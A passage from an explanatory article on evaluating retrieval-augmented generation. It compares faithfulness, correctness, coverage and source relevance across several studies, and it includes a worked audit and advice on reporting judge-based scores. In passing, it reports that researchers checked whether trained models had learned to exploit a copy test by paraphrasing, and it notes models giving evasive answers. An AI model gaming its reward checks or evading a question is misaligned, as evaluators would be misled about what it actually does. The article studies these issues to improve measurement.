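| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 35.1% → 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 34.7% → 35.7% |

In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the unsupported share fell and the models copied less, refused less and wrote fewer vacuous sentences. Each part of the method seems to contribute. When Pham and colleagues removed the copy test for Qwen3.5-9B, the average copy share rose above its level before training. Removing the vacuity test doubled the unsupported share on one of the unseen datasets.

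Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, they marked 33.2% of sampled sentences as unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a reduction of about 25%. The reduction was 38% by the judge's figures for the same model and dataset.

Exact match, the one measure that uses outside evidence, hardly changed for any model. ASC made the models' own sentences more faithful to the passages without making the answers measurably more correct. Because it compares sentences only with the passages, a model trained on false passages would learn to put false claims into its own words.

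A team choosing between the trained models by faithfulness alone would probably not pick ASC, which averaged 90.6% over the 20 combinations, compared with 92.7% for GRPO with a KL penalty. But when human annotators compared 75 pairs of answers, they preferred ASC's answer in 28 and the other answer in 14, and had no preference in the remaining 33.

The method was tested only on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and most of the results come from a single training run. The copy test detects only matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as self-written. Pham and colleagues checked whether the models had learned to exploit this, and found fewer near-copies than before training in 17 of the 20 combinations.

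The copy test can also penalise a good answer. If the museum's page says that it "now closes at 7 p.m.", the answer "The museum now closes at 7 p.m." counts as copied and gets no credit, just like an answer with an invented time.

ASC also makes models refuse less often. Before training, most refusals were for questions that the passages didn't answer. Afterwards, the models tried to answer most of those questions, and the judge usually preferred the original refusal. If a product has to flag questions that its documents don't cover, its model would need a separate reward for doing so.

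### The case for copying

Some researchers want models to copy more. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, accepted at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can't distort a sentence it quotes word for word, and that readers can trace a quotation back to its source. They started from the same pattern in RAGTruth, where, of six models, those that copied more had fewer unsupported words in their answers.

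Researchers prompted a model to write answers made largely of text from the passages, filtered the answers for support, relevance and fluency, and used DPO to train other models to prefer them. The process required only 365 questions. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 92.6% on FaithEval's counterfactual questions, compared with 68.1% for the best competing method.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the expected answers to those questions are false. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from the same set, and where an answer key was available, Long and colleagues added the expected answer to the preferred response. The model had therefore been trained to follow false passages on very similar questions. When they left out the added answers in a test on another dataset, ConFiQA, much of the improvement disappeared. Leaving out the high-copying responses also reduced the improvement,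 so copying did contribute.

ConFiQA is more informative because it has both true and altered passages. On its hardest questions, the training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with true passages from 90.0% to 94.9%. With altered passages, the trained model repeated the false information in 83.5% of its answers, compared with 15.5% for the untrained model when prompted to rely strictly on the passages. If those rates held in practice, the training would add more false answers than true ones once about 7% of the passages were false. The altered passages are artificial, so the real threshold could be quite different, but this kind of training needs a well-maintained collection of documents. Long and colleagues warn that their method can reproduce incorrect source material.

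The benefit also depends on whether a passage states the answer outright. Long and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions that experts had answered from research abstracts. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 84.6% on questions where the experts had agreed easily, but fell from 46.4% to 44.9% where they had first disagreed and had to negotiate an answer. Long and colleagues suggest that in the harder cases there may be no sentence the model can copy to settle the question.

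A model can copy more from the passages and still miss the expected answer if it copies the wrong text. In a comparison based on Llama 3 8B, the CoCoLex method took 98.9% of its words from the passages, but its responses contained the expected answer to only 17.9% of the FaithEval questions. Long and colleagues describe CoCoLex's behaviour as "blind copying". Their own model took 84.4% of its words from the passages and included the expected answer 37.2% of the time.

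Quotation is most useful when the exact wording matters, as in a contract or a dosage instruction, and Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary faithfulness rewards already suit such uses. It is less helpful when a user needs several passages combined or explained. Pham and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI search engines in which answers with more accurate citations contained more text copied from their sources, and people found them less useful.

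## Adding the checks that agreement cannot supply

Even the training method that gave credit only for self-written sentences left answers about as correct as before. A team that wants to know whether answers are true and complete has to measure other things as well. Four measurements cover most of what is missing:

| Measurement | Problem it detects | What it costs and needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
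| Correctness against a reference | False answers, whatever the cause | A checked answer for every test question | Errors in the reference, and questions without one |
| Coverage | Answers that leave out relevant facts | A list of relevant facts for every question | False statements about anything not on the list |
| Relevance and date of sources | Answers based on the wrong or an old document | A list of the right documents, or reliable dates | Mistakes in a relevant, current document |
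| Human audit | False or unsupported answers that the scorer accepts | Several minutes of a reviewer's time per answer, and outside evidence | Rare errors, and good answers that the scorer rejects |

### Scoring correctness separately

LiveRAG, a 2025 competition, scored the same answers for both faithfulness and correctness. Each of the 25 teams had two hours to answer 500 new questions from a collection of 15 million web documents (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025, in *SIGIR 2025*). All teams had to write their answers with the same model, so they differed mainly in how they found passages and wrote prompts.

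To score correctness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the reference answer into claims and sorted them into direct, useful and useless ones. It gave each direct or useful claim 1 if the team's answer implied it, −1 if the answer contradicted it and 0 otherwise. With *d* and *u* as the average verdicts for the direct and useful claims:

$$\text{coverage} = 0.7\,d + 0.3\,u$$

Suppose the reference contains two facts: the museum closes at 6 p.m., which is labelled direct, and last admission is at 5.30 p.m., which is labelled useful. The answer "The museum closes at 6 p.m." has a coverage of 0.7. The answer "The museum closes at 7 p.m." has a coverage of −0.7, even if the old page supports it.

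The organisers combined coverage with relatedness, which falls when an answer contains useless claims, and put the result on a scale from −1 to 2. For faithfulness, the judge compared each claim in the answer with the retrieved passages, and the average ran from −1 to 1. The teams competed in two sessions with mostly different questions. These four show how far the scores could diverge:

| Team | Correctness | Faithfulness |
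|---|---|---|
| RMIT-ADMS (session 1) | 1.20, 1st of 12 | 0.48, 1st |
| Ped100X (session 1) | 0.93, 3rd of 12 | 0.04, 10th |
| Magikarp (session 2) | 1.23, 1st of 13 | 0.66, 1st |
| AugmentRAG-TUD (session 2) | 0.53, 13th of 13 | 0.66, 2nd |

The most faithful team in each session was also the most correct, so choosing the winner by faithfulness would have worked. But in session 2, the team with the second-highest faithfulness, only 0.001 behind the first, scored lowest on correctness. The rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.39 in session 1 and 0.46 in session 2. These figures are imprecise because there were so few teams. Leaving out AugmentRAG-TUD alone would raise the session 2 correlation to 0.77.

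Ped100X's answers may have had more support than 0.04 suggests, because the judge read only the first ten passages a team submitted. Ped100X came fifth when people reviewed the 13 leading teams' answers to 105 shared questions for coverage, relatedness and quality. The reviewers did not assess faithfulness.

However, LiveRAG's reference answers were not independent of the sources, because a tool called DataMorgana generated the questions and reference answers from documents in the same collection. One published question is whether going barefoot outdoors reduces inflammation, and the reference answer is that it "has been demonstrated to decrease pro-inflammatory markers in minutes". A system that repeated this doubtful health claim would score well on both measures, while one that called the evidence weak would lose points for correctness.

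The Search part of Google DeepMind's FACTS suite has better references. *The FACTS Leaderboard* explains that three people checked each answer with Google Search, and the developers kept a question only if all three considered its answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. The five-year condition keeps the references valid for longer, but it also excludes questions like when a museum closes, for which outdated sources are a particular problem.

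The suite also includes the Grounding benchmark, which measures faithfulness to a supplied document. Of the 15 models in the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest Grounding scores (74.2% and 69.9%) but ranked 13th and 15th on Search (63.9% and 60.0%). The two benchmarks use different questions. The developers also removed Search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. Even so, a buyer who needs a model to search the web should not choose one by its Grounding score.

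Without reference answers, a team can badly overestimate its own system. Cofala, Xion and colleagues (2025) report in *RAGtifier* that they had none on the day of the LiveRAG competition, so they used Gemma 3 27B to score their answers. Its scores averaged 1.91 for correctness and 0.93 for faithfulness, while those from the organisers' judge averaged 1.13 and 0.55. The missing references can't explain the whole gap, because faithfulness doesn't depend on them and the organisers' score for it was lower by just as large a proportion. Gemma was probably also more lenient.

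Giving a lenient judge a reference answer doesn't make it strict either. In an earlier test with reference answers, Cofala and colleagues found that Gemma rated answers written without passages almost as correct as the best ones. In the competition, the organisers' judge gave the same answering model only 0.31 to 0.34 for correctness when that model answered without passages.

### Measuring what an answer leaves out

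A reference answer usually contains only some of the facts that a good reply could include. To measure coverage exactly, an evaluator needs a complete list of the relevant facts, which rarely exists for open questions. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 race data. One task is to explain an undercut, where a driver changes tyres before a rival to get ahead. The relevant facts are the lap on which each driver stopped, whether the move worked and how much time it gained. Fixed rules can extract all of these from the timing data.

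The benchmark has 7,253 such tasks from 157 races, and Santillana compared models on a sample of 207. A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program checked them against the data. Besides faithfulness, this gives an exact figure for coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant facts stated correctly}}{\text{all relevant facts}}$$

An explanation with one correct fact and nothing else has a faithfulness of 1 but a low coverage. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. These are the results for four of the six leading models tested:

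| Model | Portuguese: faithfulness | Coverage | Combined | English: faithfulness | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 was the most faithful of the six models, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last on the combined score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest combined score despite being the least faithful.

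The paper's abstract presents the 0.46 as a result for the whole benchmark, but it applies only to Portuguese, where Grok's lead in faithfulness was just 0.001. In English, Grok covered 84% of the facts and had the best combined score. The ranking changed in all three languages tested, although in English the two most faithful models merely swapped places. The experiment therefore shows that a model's faithfulness score is a poor guide to how much it leaves out, but not that faithful models generally say less.

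A second test, on weather forecasts written from official records, gives a clearer example. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest faithfulness score of the five models, 0.864, but covered 85% of the facts. The other four scored between 0.911 and 0.945 but covered only about half.

Asking for more facts did not reliably raise coverage. When Santillana told five models to state every fact that the race data supported, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Two models improved, but Grok fell from 0.84 to 0.27, which accounted for most of the drop in the average. A technical fault could explain Grok's result. Santillana reports one elsewhere in the project, where failed calls to the scoring model had counted as zero coverage and temporarily reversed a ranking.

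Even a complete list covers only the kinds of fact that its designer thought of. In one explanation, a model named Verstappen as a driver's teammate and credited him with a swing in the title fight. Neither detail was in the data the model received. The scorer did not extract claims of those kinds, so it gave the explanation a perfect faithfulness score.

When no database can supply the essential facts for an answer, people have to list them. Annotators did this for about 1,500 questions about images in the FACTS suite. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 covered the essential facts in 59.9% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 64.7%, but did both in only 44.1%. The automatic judge of coverage is imperfect, and its judgements have a rank correlation of 0.64 with those of humans.

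### Disqualifying evasive answers

Checking whether an answer addresses the request at all takes less work than listing facts, because the evaluator needs only the question and a judge. FACTS Grounding, by Jacovi and colleagues, includes this check and counts an evasive response as inaccurate even if the document supports every word. In one example, a model is asked for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and replies that wind is renewable and clean but "has some challenges too".

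In the first version of the benchmark, Jacovi and colleagues disqualified a response only if all three judge models considered it inadequate. Disqualifying these responses lowered the models' scores by 1 to 5 percentage points and changed the winner. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8% to 82.9%, behind an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at 83.6%.

The rule disqualifies a response only when all three judges agree, so it probably misses most evasive answers. On a test set of 450 responses, the judges individually missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the inadequate ones, so together they can't have caught more than 19%. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on faithfulness. A team that worries more about evasive answers could disqualify a response when any one judge objects, but it would also wrongly disqualify more good ones.

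Refusals need a separate count. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, separates the error rate among answered questions from the error rate among all questions:

$$\text{errors per question} = \text{share answered} \times \text{errors per answer}$$

A system that answers 90% of questions and gets 10% of those wrong makes 9 errors per 100 questions. A second system that answers 30% and gets 20% of those wrong makes 6, although its answers are wrong twice as often. Reports of either error rate, per question asked or per answer given, should therefore include the share of questions answered.

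### Checking whether the sources are the right ones

An answer can address the question and match its source closely when the source is the wrong document. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, measures this in a small research assistant that runs on a laptop. The assistant wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, each taken from the title and abstract of a real paper. Chaganti treated the papers in that paper's own reference list as the right sources, and calculated

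$$\text{trustworthy coverage} = \text{faithfulness} \times \text{share of the right sources cited}$$

In one condition the assistant had to find its own sources, and in the other Chaganti supplied papers from the reference list. These are the results when the model could read 1,500 characters of each source:

| Sources | Faithfulness | Right sources cited | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
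| Found by the retriever | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |
| Taken from the reference list | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |

Faithfulness was the same in both conditions, even though 31% of the papers that the assistant cited in the first one were not on the reference list. Trustworthy coverage was almost 50% higher with the right sources. (It differs slightly from the product of the two averages because Chaganti multiplied the scores for each question first.)

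The measure also helps to find the cause. The retriever found only 43% of the right papers, and the assistant cited more than 90% of those, so better retrieval would help much more than better writing. In a separate test with shorter briefs, Chaganti used a filter to delete claims that their sources didn't support. Faithfulness rose from 0.437 to 0.689, but the share of right sources cited fell from 0.385 to 0.267. Trustworthy coverage barely improved, from 0.168 to 0.184.

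The calculation measures less than its name implies. It does not check whether the cited papers are correct, and another paper could support a claim just as well as one on the reference list. It also excludes sentences without a citation, which made up 54% of the briefs in the first condition. Two automatic scorers agreed on only 75% of the cited claims, and Chaganti did not compare either with human judgements.

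Asking a judge whether each cited page is relevant takes less work than compiling a list of the right sources, but it doesn't show whether the pages support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the citations in research reports written by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 81–96% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 39–77% supported the claims citing them. When GPT-5.4 could make up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers call their support measure "factual accuracy", but their judge compared each claim only with the cited page, so a claim copied from a false page would pass.

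Relevance checks also miss outdated pages. Huang calls a document that still names an institution's former head "topically perfect and temporally wrong". To catch such pages, a system can record when someone last confirmed each document and flag any answer that relies on one not confirmed recently. The date on a page can mislead, because a museum might update its page to announce an exhibition but leave an old closing time on it.

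### A worked audit of accepted answers

No automatic check in the previous sections would reliably detect that a relevant, recent page is wrong. To estimate how often such errors are missed, someone has to check a sample of the answers that the scorer accepted against other sources.

Suppose a scorer with FaithJudge's error rates checks 1,000 answers, of which 900 are supported. It accepts 780 of the supported answers and 19 of the 100 unsupported ones. Suppose also that 6% of the supported answers are false because their passage is false. The 6% is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the documents.

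| Accepted answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by a true passage | 733 | 91.7% |
| Supported by a false passage | 47 | 5.9% |
| Not supported | 19 | 2.4% |

Of the accepted answers, 47 are false because of errors in the source, about two and a half times the 19 that the scorer should have rejected. Some of those 19 may happen to be true, so between 47 and 66 of the accepted answers are false.

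With a perfect scorer, 6% of the accepted answers would still be false, compared with at most 2.4% with the existing scorer and only true passages. This team should therefore work on the documents before looking for a better scorer.

The team doesn't know these numbers in advance, so it draws 200 of the 799 accepted answers at random. A reviewer checks each one against its passages and then against outside evidence, for example by calling the museum. On average, the sample would contain 183 answers with no problem, 12 that repeat a false passage and 5 that their passages don't support. Without the outside evidence, the reviewer would find only the 5 unsupported answers. If both checks together take ten minutes per answer, reviewing the sample would take about 33 hours.

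With 12 cases in 200, the 95% confidence interval for answers based on a false passage runs from 3.5% to 10%. For the unsupported answers, it runs from 1% to 6%. The reviewer should also record which passage caused each error. If all 12 came from the same outdated page, correcting that page would remove them all, but the 3.5% to 10% interval would be too narrow because the errors were not independent.

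Reviewers should check one claim at a time, to avoid the averaging bias that Zhang and colleagues found in labels for whole summaries. The problem seems rarer in two other collections they studied, where all five judge models flagged a sentence in only 2% and 7% of the summaries that people had called faithful. But Zhang and colleagues also found unsupported claims inside single sentences that people had labelled as faithful, so even one sentence can be too much to check at once.

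An audit of accepted answers leaves out the 201 that the scorer rejected. If the team also checked a sample of 50 rejected answers, it would find about 30 supported ones and could estimate how many usable answers it is withholding.

### How to report the score

With these results, the team could write:

> The scorer accepted 799 of 1,000 answers. Reviewers checked a random sample of 200 accepted answers against the retrieved passages and outside evidence. The passages did not support 5 of the 200 answers (2.5%; 95% interval 1–6%), and another 12 repeated a false passage (6%; 3.5–10%).

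A reader also needs some details to interpret the scorer's figure:

- the scorer's name, version and threshold, and whether the score counts claims or whole answers
- how the scorer treats refusals and claims that the source doesn't mention
- its false acceptance and false rejection rates on answers from this system
- the share of questions answered, and coverage if the team measured it
- the copy share, and when someone last checked the documents

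If the team also wants to report what share of all answers is supported, it should first correct the acceptance rate for the scorer's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that most evaluations give a single figure without a confidence interval. It recommends an interval that reflects the limited numbers of both test answers and human labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this correction can fail. The correction formula divides by a quantity called Youden's *J*:

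$$J = 1 - \text{FAR} - \text{FRR}$$

FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. With FaithJudge's rates, *J* is 0.68, so an error of one percentage point in the measured acceptance rate becomes about 1.5 points after correction. If *J* were 0.1, the same error would become 10 points.

Comparing two systems is even riskier, because a judge may assess one system's answers better than the other's. Fiedler tested this with biology questions that had known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

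| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, with human labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse, and its confidence interval did not reveal the error. PPI++ starts with human labels for a sample of one model's answers, then adjusts for the difference between the judge's average score on that sample and its average on the full test. It ranked the correct model first but still overstated the lead.

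Fiedler therefore recommends labelling some answers from every system and reporting *J* for each, with a confidence interval. If *J* is low or differs a lot between systems, the report's claim should be weaker. Close results need caution even when *J* looks acceptable. On mathematics questions, the two models were actually 0.3 points apart, but the judge's raw verdicts put Qwen ahead by 4.6 points, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.
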